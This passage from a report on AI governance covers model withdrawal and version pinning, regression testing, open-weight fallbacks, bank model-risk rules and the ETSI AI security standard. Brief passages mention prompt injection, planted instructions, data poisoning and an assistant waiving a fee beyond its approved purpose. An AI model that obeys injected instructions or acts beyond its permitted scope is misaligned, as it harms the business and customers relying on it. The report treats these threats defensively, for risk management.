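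In hindsight, therefore, a team that moved all its work to another editor in October did not need to. Whether the move was a mistake depends on the odds at the time. If a planned move takes 10 days of staff time and a rushed one takes 40, moving early saves time on average only when the chance of a cutoff is above one in four. Most teams could have done less, such as spending a day or two testing the alternatives and putting off the move until early November.

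*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by bringing their own keys and paying OpenAI directly at standard prices. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access routed through Cursor, which a personal key cannot replace. A team can find out which of these features it relies on by trying a key for a day.

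The law would have been little help. Under EU rules in force since September 2025, cloud customers can switch provider on two months' notice and move their assets within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service. It is also unsettled whether a model API counts as a cloud service under the rules.

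In an earlier case, in June 2025, Anthropic blocked another coding tool, Windsurf, from its Claude models when it emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A risk assessment should therefore list the takeover of any vendor that resells a model as a possible cause of losing access to that model.

### Scheduled retirement

Providers withdraw most models because they have newer ones and do not want to keep running the old ones. OpenAI puts each model in its API into one of three states. An active model has no announced shutdown date, a deprecated model still works but has one, and a model past that date no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

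The notice providers give before withdrawing a model varies widely. On 2 June, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would remove several image models on 1 December. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an unofficial guide, lists a minimum of three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for preview models. Safety or legal concerns can shorten all of these periods. A preview model is therefore a poor choice for tier 1.

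A provider can also withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed in the API. If the shop's marketing staff had used GPT-4o in ChatGPT and its support assistant had called the same model over the API, only the marketing staff would have lost it. An inventory that records only "GPT-4o" cannot show which uses are affected, so each entry also needs to state whether the model is used through ChatGPT or the API.

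A model that remains in the API may not stay there long either. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would remove o3, an older model, from ChatGPT on 26 August after 90 days' notice but keep it in the API "for now". The technical site Private DevOps later listed o3's April 2025 version in a round of API shutdowns, alongside versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI retires on 11 December. The site adds that Microsoft keeps a separate calendar for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, so a team that uses both OpenAI's API and Azure has to track two sets of dates.

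OpenAI emails the warnings to affected customers, but the message may go to whoever opened the account three years ago. If a vendor's product contains the model, the vendor gets the email and its customers may hear nothing. The person listed in the inventory as the model's owner should receive the notice.

*Deprecation notice*, a copy of an OpenAI email on the company's developer forum, lists at least seven model versions for shutdown on 23 July 2026. OpenAI's seven-hour outage happened on the same day. An engineer whose software still used one of those versions would have seen errors and reasonably waited for OpenAI to recover, but the old version would still have been unavailable after the outage ended.

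### Entering withdrawal in the risk assessment

The same few questions apply to each kind of withdrawal, although the answers differ. The last two rows below are suggestions for the deployer.

| | Fable 5 | Cursor | Scheduled API retirement | Change under the same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Government order | Takeover of a vendor | Provider has newer models | New filter or model update |
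| Notice | None | 76 days, later extended | Two weeks to six months in the cases above | Often none |
| What it hits | Every use of Fable 5, on every host | OpenAI models inside one editor | Software that names the old version | Some requests, without an error message |
| Fallback | Older Claude model, another provider | Own API key, other models in the editor | A newer model, after testing | Another model for the affected task |
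| Contract term to check | Right to suspend for legal reasons; refunds | Change of control; duty to pass on notice | Minimum notice | Notice of material changes |
| Who decides to switch | On-call engineering owner | Head of development | Engineering owner | Engineering and security owners |

Whoever decides to change models needs the authority to do so before a withdrawal happens. The order of 12 June arrived on a Friday night in Europe, and an engineer who had to reach a director for approval might have waited until Monday. When a company has plenty of notice, the more likely problem is that nobody starts preparing, even though everyone knows the date.

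A contract cannot override a government order, but it can determine who bears the financial loss. A deployer that has committed to a year's spending should ask for a refund or the right to end the contract if the provider withdraws the model. It should also ask vendors that resell models for prompt notice of any change in supply. Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*, a company blog post about industrial software, recommends asking vendors which model their product contains and whether anyone has tested the fallback. A large bank can probably get such terms, but a small business will mostly have to accept the standard ones and focus on its fallback.

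### Staying on a fixed version

Providers often give a model both an alias and a dated name. The alias, such as "gpt-5-mini", can point to whatever version the provider chooses, while the dated name, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", points to one version. Version pinning means using the dated name so that the provider cannot replace the model without the customer's knowledge.

The difference confuses even people who work with these models. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether the gpt-5-mini alias will keep working after the dated version shuts down, which model it will then point to, and whether moving to the alias is a safe way to migrate. If the alias keeps working, moving to it would avoid an error on the shutdown date, but it would also put a model the customer has not tested into service.

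Pinning gives the shop time. A customer who pinned GPT-5's first version, released on 7 August 2025, could keep it until 11 December 2026, about 16 months. During that time, the model would apply the shop's tested refund rules in much the same way. The shop would also keep all the old model's weaknesses, including vulnerability to any prompt injection that later versions resist. When it moved to GPT-5.5, the replacement OpenAI recommends, it would face all the changes at once because it had skipped the versions in between. After the shutdown, requests to the old model return errors, even for customers who haven't switched yet.

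Pinning a model version still leaves the provider free to change its filters. Fable 5's new classifier changed what customers received, although the model's name stayed the same. Customers have even less control over chat products. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, it also removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, The Decoder reported. Any staff instructions that told people to open Canvas would have become out of date.

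For a tier-1 service, pinning is usually right, provided the organisation tests each new version when it comes out and upgrades perhaps twice a year. For an internal chatbot, the alias is fine, because an occasional odd answer is less trouble than keeping up with versions.

### Testing a replacement

A migration needs regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. The shop can start from several hundred real conversations with the personal data removed. Staff record the right outcome for each, and engineers run both the old and new models on the same cases. The tests should cover refund decisions, facts from the returns policy, whether the model calls the right tool with the right order number, and how it handles messages that contain planted instructions. They should also measure cost and speed.

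Two overall scores can hide a lot, so it helps to compare the models case by case. Suppose that the shop has 500 refund requests, with these invented results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 470 | 20 |
| **Old model wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The old model gets 490 cases right (98%) and the new one 476 (95.2%). Their results match on 474 cases, so the comparison depends on the other 26, of which the old model gets 20 right and the new one 6. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to get any of those 26 right, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. The new model is therefore very probably worse at this task with the present prompt.

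Somebody then has to read the 20 cases. If the new model asked for a photograph of the damage before refunding, the shop might prefer that. If it paid refunds on goods that customers had never returned, the shop needs to change the prompt and run everything again. When another model grades the answers, as is common for large test sets, engineers should pin the grader's version too, because a change in the scores could otherwise come from the grader.

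After these tests, the shop can disconnect the new model's tools and send it copies of live questions, then give it a small share of real customers. The shop should keep the old version ready throughout. A plausible schedule is one week for the first tests, two for fixing prompts, one for copied questions, two for a growing share of customers, and two in which the shop can still return to the old version. This takes eight weeks, so a customer on GPT-5's first version would have had to begin by 16 October.

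Eight weeks fits within the 76 days that Cursor had, but not within the two weeks that a preview model may get. Inzonex argues that ten weeks is enough for a code editor but not for requalifying a system inside a regulated process. This is probably right for a factory that must document every change, which should keep a second model approved at all times.

Starting very early also has a drawback, because a team may test a replacement that the provider later stops recommending. In the notice of 2 June, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement for gpt-image-1-mini, but a later edition instead recommends two newer models from the 2.6 series. A team that had already moved to gpt-image-2 does not need to move again yet.

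Some differences between models do not show up in their answers but still make switching harder. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so a company that promised its customers quicker deletion could not simply switch to it. Embedding models turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. The numbers from one model do not match those from another, so an organisation that replaces its embedding model has to process every document again before the search works.

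### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, protects the shop against withdrawal better than a second closed model does. Once the shop has a copy, no provider can retire it or cut off access over a dispute with another company. A government could still forbid its use, but it would have to act against the shop and not just against one supplier.

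An open-weight fallback only has to pass the shop's own tests, so it matters less that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 order, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. That is one narrow task, and Anthropic wanted to show that its model had done nothing special. Answering questions about parcels is easier still, but a coding agent that works alone for hours may well get noticeably worse after the switch.

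Hardware is the larger difficulty for a small organisation. A model with a trillion weights stored at four bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. Seven graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each could just hold it, but the shop would want eight because conversations in progress also need memory. At an assumed €2.50 per card per hour, eight cards running continuously cost about €175,000 a year. Renting them only in an emergency is far cheaper, but the shop might then be looking for machines on the same day as everyone else who had lost the same model. If a smaller model that fits on one card passes the tests, running it continuously would cost about €22,000 a year.

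The shop also takes over work that the provider used to do. Its engineers must install security fixes for the software that runs the model. Nobody outside the shop will fix the weights, so if researchers publish a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions, the shop has to filter out the phrase, retrain the model or move to a newer release. The download does not include the provider's safety classifiers.

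Access control needs as much care. Anyone who can replace the weights file can change how the assistant decides refunds, so very few people should have permission to replace it. Before each start, the software should check that the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, matches a trusted record. The shop also needs its own keys and logs, and someone to remove employees' access when they leave.

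For most organisations, the sensible compromise is to rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it and to keep a downloaded copy. The host buys the GPUs and patches the servers. If the host stops offering the model, the organisation can move the same weights to another host and keep most of its prompts and tests. Sending the rented model a few real questions every day would show whether it still works.

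## How financial regulators classify models and their suppliers

The online shop can choose any tier for its support assistant, but a bank may have to justify the same choice to a government examiner. Bank regulators were ranking models long before language models existed. The US agencies consider how much harm a model's errors could do. Regulators in the EU and the UK also identify suppliers whose failure would hurt many financial firms at once, and oversee those suppliers directly. Neither approach fully covers a bank that rents a language model through a cloud company.

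### How SR 26-2 ranks a model

On 17 April 2026 three US agencies issued joint guidance on the models that banks use to lend, price products and detect fraud. The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, from April 2011. The agencies wanted to clarify the old principles and fit them to each bank's size, complexity and use of models.

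Financial regulators use "model" more narrowly than engineers do, to mean a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data and produces numerical estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet sums and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a rule that blocks any transfer above $10,000 to a new payee.

Suppose a bank has a classifier that estimates how likely a customer is to default on a loan from their account history. It produces a number and no text, so it is not generative. The marketing team uses it to decide who gets a leaflet about a budgeting app, and the lending team uses it to approve or refuse loans.

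The classifier's inherent risk comes from how it works, and rises with complexity, poor data and the number of important assumptions. This risk is much the same in both teams' uses as long as they feed the classifier the same kind of data.

Exposure is how much the bank's business decisions depend on a model's output. If the marketing team sends 100,000 leaflets a year at 50 cents each, it can waste at most $50,000 a year. The lending team makes 20,000 loans a year, averaging $10,000, so $200 million of lending depends on the classifier. If the classifier predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 4% do, and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the extra 200 defaults cost $1.2 million.

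Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank manage its financial risks or meet regulatory requirements, so the lending model's purpose makes it riskier than the leaflet model. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. The agencies judge overall model risk by considering inherent risk in light of materiality, but they give no formula for this. They warn that a sound, accurate model can still be high-risk if the bank misuses it.

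### What materiality changes

An inventory needs enough information for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all its models together. It should list the classifier's marketing and lending uses separately. If it lists only the marketing use, nobody may notice when the lending team adopts the classifier, because the code has not changed. The inventory should also show that both uses rely on the same account data, because one faulty data feed could cause errors in both.

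Validation checks whether a model works as expected and identifies its limits. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest that the bank inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

One part of validation checks conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, data and assumptions suit the job. A classifier built on existing customers may work badly on loan applicants who have just opened an account. Another part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. With 20,000 borrowers and a true default rate of 3%, chance would rarely move the number of defaults more than about 50 from the expected 600, if borrowers default independently. The 800 defaults in the example would therefore need explaining.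 The classifier might be wrong, or a recession might have hit many borrowers at once.

The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its results can look good even if the classifier rejects many reliable borrowers.

After a model is validated, the bank keeps monitoring it because customers, products and markets change. If performance drops, the bank can adjust the model's output, rebuild the model or stop using it.

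The agencies also want "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine the model critically throughout its life and get changes made. These experts need enough knowledge to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to get it fixed. For example, a colleague whose bonus depends on the number of loans may have the knowledge but lacks the independence, while an outside consultant may have both but lack the standing to get anyone to act on the report.

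The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep its code and training data secret, but the bank can test the model on past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. The bank should also find out what it can about the model's design and training data, document any customisation, and keep checking the results.

SR 26-2 does not prescribe schedules or staffing. A bank that followed it might reasonably end up with something like this:

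| | Leaflets | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | At most $50,000 a year | $200 million of lending a year |
| Purpose | Advertising | Managing credit risk |
| Materiality | Low | High |
| Validation | Brief check that the scores are sensible | Full review of design, data and outcomes before use |
| Monitoring | Yearly, plus a check on whether anyone has found a new use for the scores | Monthly, with limits that trigger a review |
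| Challenge | A colleague outside the marketing team | Independent specialists who can stop the model's use |

Treating every model like the lending model would be expensive. If a full validation takes two specialists six weeks, a bank with 200 models would need 2,400 specialist-weeks to validate them all each year, or about 52 full-time people working 46 weeks each. If only 30 models are highly material, eight people can validate those each year. The team that owns a model has a reason to call it immaterial, so somebody independent should check the low rankings too.

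### The limits of the guidance

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices".

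Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models, such as the classifier, stay in scope. The footnote still tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls the excluded models need.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would ask the public "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report of 12 June, still described this request as a plan, and no record of its publication has turned up since. The FDIC has issued a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program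 as AI threats grow*.

### What examiners ask in the meantime

Examiners have begun questioning banks about AI without waiting for the request. By June, according to CNA, they were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and were asking about vendors, the vendors' subcontractors, contingency plans and "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from October, says they also asked how banks limit their AI agents, trace the agents' decisions and shut them down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree with what the OCC later published.

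PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that state examiners may also require a bank to produce its software and vendor inventories, even if it reports no AI use. A vendor may have added a model in a routine update without anyone at the bank noticing.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in everyday business. The title is the US government's current term for AI in general and does not refer to machines cleverer than people. The framework covers generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

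The OCC's supervisory framework describes four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), tier 1 is for systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists other factors, including whether the bank can reverse an action and explain an output. The OCC does not assign fixed controls to any tier.

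A system's risk depends more on its consequences than on its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 would probably cover neither, since it excludes both fixed rules and generative AI.

The framework also suggests a fuller inventory than SR 26-2 does. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that each entry would link a use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and backup arrangements. Each use would have a written purpose, with limits that the bank can test. If a bank approves an assistant only to explain fees and the assistant waives one, examiners may treat that as a control failure, even if the customer deserved the waiver. This is strict but sensible, because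 the assistant might next waive a fee for a customer who did not deserve it.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a model once may not be enough when its outputs vary, or when a prompt or a vendor's update changes how it behaves. A bank would then have to keep repeating its tests.

This framework creates no new requirements for banks either, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. It applies only to the institutions that the OCC supervises. Still, it makes sense for a bank to read the questions before its examination. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a law firm's advice to document what each tool may do, which customer data it can reach and who can shut it down. A small bank can do most of that in a few days.

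National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that an existing vendor may change the model in its product or add an agent under a contract that doesn't mention AI. It recommends considering an addendum that covers such changes, incident reports, audits and liability. Law firms earn money from drafting these clauses, but the problem is real.

### Was it right to leave generative AI out?

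There is a reasonable case for footnote 3, because SR 26-2 relies on comparing estimates with outcomes. A language model's reply to a complaint is not an estimate, so nobody can check it against next year's defaults. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report from spring 2026 that lists weak explainability and unsettled validation methods among the problems of advanced AI. If the agencies had prescribed a validation method in April, they might have picked the wrong one.

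Premature guidance can also last a long time. SR 11-7 stayed in force for 15 years. Banks may treat even voluntary guidance as compulsory, and in 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

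Critics object that the agencies left out the models that banks most need help with. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, complains that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out the problems of AI, especially agents, by themselves. It cites a nearly elevenfold rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, which is less alarming than it looks because few people used generative AI in 2021. The OCC's spring report is better evidence for the critics. According to Goodwin, the OCC expected that banks might use more generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions", the decisions for which SR 26-2 recommends the most oversight.

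The exclusion also gives banks an incentive to replace models the guidance covers with ones it doesn't. Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with a language model that scores each loan application from 0 to 100. The score does the same job and the same $200 million depends on it, but on a plain reading of footnote 3 the new model is out of scope. The bank would still have to obey lending law and manage its risks, as American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues, but it would have less guidance for a model that is harder to check.

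The agencies were probably right not to prescribe validation methods for language models, but they excluded more than they needed to. A bank can list a model, judge how much depends on it and appoint an independent critic even if nobody knows how to validate it. Less than seven months later, the OCC's framework restored much of what the agencies had excluded, for the banks the OCC supervises.

### Supervising the suppliers

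The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms' use of technology and the companies that supply it. Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* lists their criteria: how far the financial system relies on a supplier, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated the market is, and how much damage a disruption could do. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

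One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each designated supplier. It can demand information, investigate and inspect premises, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. The authorities can also recommend changes and require a plan to fix problems. If a serious problem persists, national regulators may eventually make banks suspend or stop using the service. They would probably hesitate, because making many banks leave a large cloud company quickly could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

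In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* lists the criteria as the concentration of a supplier's services among financial firms, how material those services are, and anything else that could spread the harm. The first designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

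Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The regulators can make and enforce rules for these suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. They oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

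No company whose main business is developing AI models is on either list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models but are listed as cloud companies. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, a Reuters report of 2 December 2026, confirms that the EU list includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the July designations, the committee noted that the government might need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

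DORA can affect a model developer before regulators designate it as a critical supplier. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that EU financial firms must include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, covering incident notices, recovery plans, data return, audits and the right to end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also take part in security tests that imitate real attackers. In July 2026 the EU authorities set out how they expect firms to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models, but placed no new legal duties on developers.

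Supplier failures are common enough to justify regulators' attention. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* attributes about 29% of them to suppliers. About 10% were cybersecurity incidents. Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption.

It is too early to tell whether designation reduces these failures. According to CNA, a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. Both companies had been on the EU list for about a year. Nobody knows how many outages there would have been without oversight.

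### A rented language model under both approaches

Suppose a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock to draft replies to customers who dispute card payments. Amazon's cloud business is on the EU and UK lists, but Anthropic is on neither. SR 26-2 does not cover the model, though the bank could choose to apply the same methods to it. The two approaches would then catch different problems:

| What goes wrong | Methods of SR 26-2, applied voluntarily | EU and UK supplier rules |
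|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service fails | The inventory shows which work stops | Regulators can press Amazon to improve, if this service is in scope |
| Anthropic withdraws the model | The inventory shows which work needs another model | No direct oversight of Anthropic; DORA's contract terms may help an EU bank to leave |
| An update makes the drafts worse | Monitoring can catch it | Likely to miss it, since the service is still running |
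| Staff start sending drafts unread | Materiality rises, so the bank reviews the use again | Miss it |
| Many banks depend on the same model | Each bank sees only its own exposure | Can catch it, but only if regulators designate the developer |

The last row is the best argument for designating model developers. If ten banks each handle 6% of a country's card disputes and all use the same model, a failure of that model would affect 60% of the country's disputes on the same day, though each bank would see only a modest problem in its own figures. Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider what its models have in common, but it cannot see what its competitors use.

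Designation might have given banks better information during the 18 days without Claude Fable 5, but it would not have kept the model available in June, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the US government. For now, a bank has to manage this dependency itself. Its inventory should list the cloud company and the model's developer separately, with a fallback for losing either one.

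## A security standard that assigns duties: ETSI EN 304 223

A firm that rents a model has to know which security tasks are its own and which belong to the provider. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a standard numbered EN 304 223, divides these tasks by role for organisations in any industry. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it in December 2025. The standard is 16 pages long and covers an AI system from design to disposal.

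### Origin and roles

*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the UK trade association techUK, names the standard's two main sources as the UK government's voluntary code of practice and a set of guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and made it a European Standard eight months later. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the new standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

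ETSI sets out 13 principles in five phases. Four concern design (staff training, building for security, threat modelling and human responsibility) and five concern development (assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation and testing). One concerns deployment (what to tell users), two concern maintenance (updates and monitoring), and one concerns the end of life. The duties to keep an inventory and check suppliers fall under development, so a firm that rents its model would miss them if it skipped that phase as somebody else's job.

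Nearly all the duties fall on three roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or an AI system. A System Operator, which this report calls the deployer, puts the system into its own infrastructure or maintains it. A Data Custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. ETSI also defines End-users, who may be customers or employees, and Affected Entities, which need not interact with the system. One organisation can hold several roles.

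The online shop is the deployer of its support assistant and the Data Custodian for its returns policy and order records. ETSI's definition of a Developer includes adapting a system as well as a model. The shop doesn't change the model's weights, but it writes the system prompt, adds the documents and connects the refund tool, which probably counts as adapting the system and makes the shop a Developer too.

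This matters because only Developers have to keep an audit trail of a system's prompts. If the shop were not a Developer, nobody would have to record changes to the prompt used to decide refunds, since the provider doesn't write it. The shop would do well to accept the role.

### What ETSI requires and what it recommends

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The balance between them varies a good deal across the six principles that matter most to a deployer:

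| Principle | Provisions | Containing a "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and risks | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 2 | 2 | 0 |

EN 304 223 requires developers and deployers to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. It recommends that they review the threat model regularly and cover attacks specific to AI. ETSI's examples are data poisoning (planting malicious training data), model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). All three concern training data, which a shop that rents its model never handles. Prompt injection is a more likely problem for the shop, but ETSI mentions it only in the introduction. The list of examples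 is open-ended, so the shop can and should add prompt injection to its threat model.

They shall also repeat the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting. This is clearly right if the shop raises its refund cap from €50 to €200, but if it made four changes a week and each review took two hours, it would spend 416 hours a year on reviews. It could instead spend ten minutes checking whether each change affects money, data, tools or permissions, and fully review only those that do. If 20 changes a year needed a full review, the total would be about 75 hours.

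Under ETSI EN 304 223, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must document the security risks and its plans for reducing them. ETSI doesn't explicitly ask for a written record of later reviews, but the shop should keep one so that the next engineer knows why the cap was €50.

Developers, deployers and Data Custodians must all keep the inventory, and it has to show how assets depend on each other. In the shop's case, it would show that the assistant and the warehouse software share a key to the order database. But ETSI does not require an owner or a tier for each entry, so the shop could comply fully and its night engineer might still not know who may switch the assistant off. Deployers must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but ETSI only recommends being able to restore a known good state.

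ETSI's principle on human responsibility is mostly about oversight. Developers and deployers should build the system so that people can supervise it, and Developers should make its outputs easy to assess. The only mandatory provision, marked by "shall", applies when an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk. The organisation must then build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. If the shop's risk assessment assumes that staff approve every refund above €50, the software has to hold those refunds until someone approves them, and a written rule in the staff handbook would not be enough. None of these provisions requires the shop to record who is responsible.

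The supply-chain principle is the strictest. A deployer that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the choice in writing and must share that document with its users. It must also assess the risk and put controls in place. Developers and deployers must re-run evaluations on any released model they plan to use, though ETSI does not specify which evaluations. The shop can run its own few hundred refund cases, though it can't repeat a provider's entire test programme.

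The standard also requires deployers to tell users before updating a model. The shop can do this reliably only if it pins the model version, so following the standard almost requires pinning.

The monitoring duties are much looser. The standard requires deployers to log what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate incidents and fix weaknesses. It only recommends analysing the logs for unwanted outputs, intrusions and gradual changes in behaviour, so a firm could meet the requirement without reading them. It also sets no minimum time for keeping the logs. It recommends monitoring the model's internal states where this would help, but a customer can't normally do this through a provider's API.

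A Developer or deployer that decommissions a model or system must involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. ETSI does not require a record of the deletion. The deletion rule could conflict with keeping an old prompt and its tests as a fallback, but the shop can avoid this by treating the old configuration as in service until it no longer needs the option to switch back.

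### Dividing the duties between provider and shop

The table below assumes that the shop rents its model through the provider's API and counts as the Developer of its own prompts and tools.

| Area | Provider | Shop | Both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Shall report threats it cannot resolve | Shall pass these warnings on to users | Shall analyse threats and manage risks | No deadline for warnings |
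| Inventory | Lists its models, training data and servers | Lists its prompts, documents, tools and keys | Shall include dependencies | No owner or tier |
| Human responsibility | Should help people assess the model's outputs | Should do the same for the assistant | Shall make oversight work where it controls a risk | No named person |
| Supplier checks | Should share design documents and test findings | Shall carry out due diligence on the provider | Shall re-run evaluations | Shop must ask, but provider need not answer in full |
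| Model changes | Shall give notice of security updates; should help customers test changes | Shall tell users before updating | | No required notice of other changes |
| System prompt | | Shall keep an audit trail | | Duty disappears if the shop is not a Developer |
| Monitoring | | Shall log actions; should analyse the logs | Should track performance over time | Nobody has to read the logs |
| End of life | Deletes what it holds when it retires a model | Deletes what it holds when it retires the assistant | Shall involve Data Custodians | No notice to customers, no proof of deletion |

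The gap in supplier checks is awkward for the shop, which has to investigate a provider far larger than itself. The standard requires the provider to explain how it uses data and to give the shop what it needs to write guidance for its own users. It only recommends much of the other information the shop would want to see. It also recommends that the shop ensure the provider follows the standard, but a small customer cannot do this. The shop can ask the provider for a written statement and record the answer or the lack of one.

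The standard does not require a provider to warn customers before it retires a model. It recommends that providers offer versioned APIs, which help with planned changes, but sets no minimum notice period or lifetime for a version. The shop must create, test and maintain a recovery plan, which is the only part of the standard that would help in a sudden withdrawal such as that of Claude Fable 5.

The duty to warn users also needs some judgement. No provider can fully prevent prompt injection, so the shop would have to tell its users about it, and ETSI recommends a detailed description. Support staff need that detail, but giving it to customers would mainly help fraudsters. It would be better to tell customers only that the assistant can make mistakes and that staff check large refunds.

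The division of duties is less clear when a cloud company hosts the model. ETSI's definition of a deployer includes businesses that deploy models for other organisations under contract, so the shop and its cloud company might both be deployers of the same model. Both would then have a duty to log, and each might assume that the other was doing it. ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud companies support compliance, and the contract is a good place to state who keeps which logs.

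### NIST's additions to an existing framework

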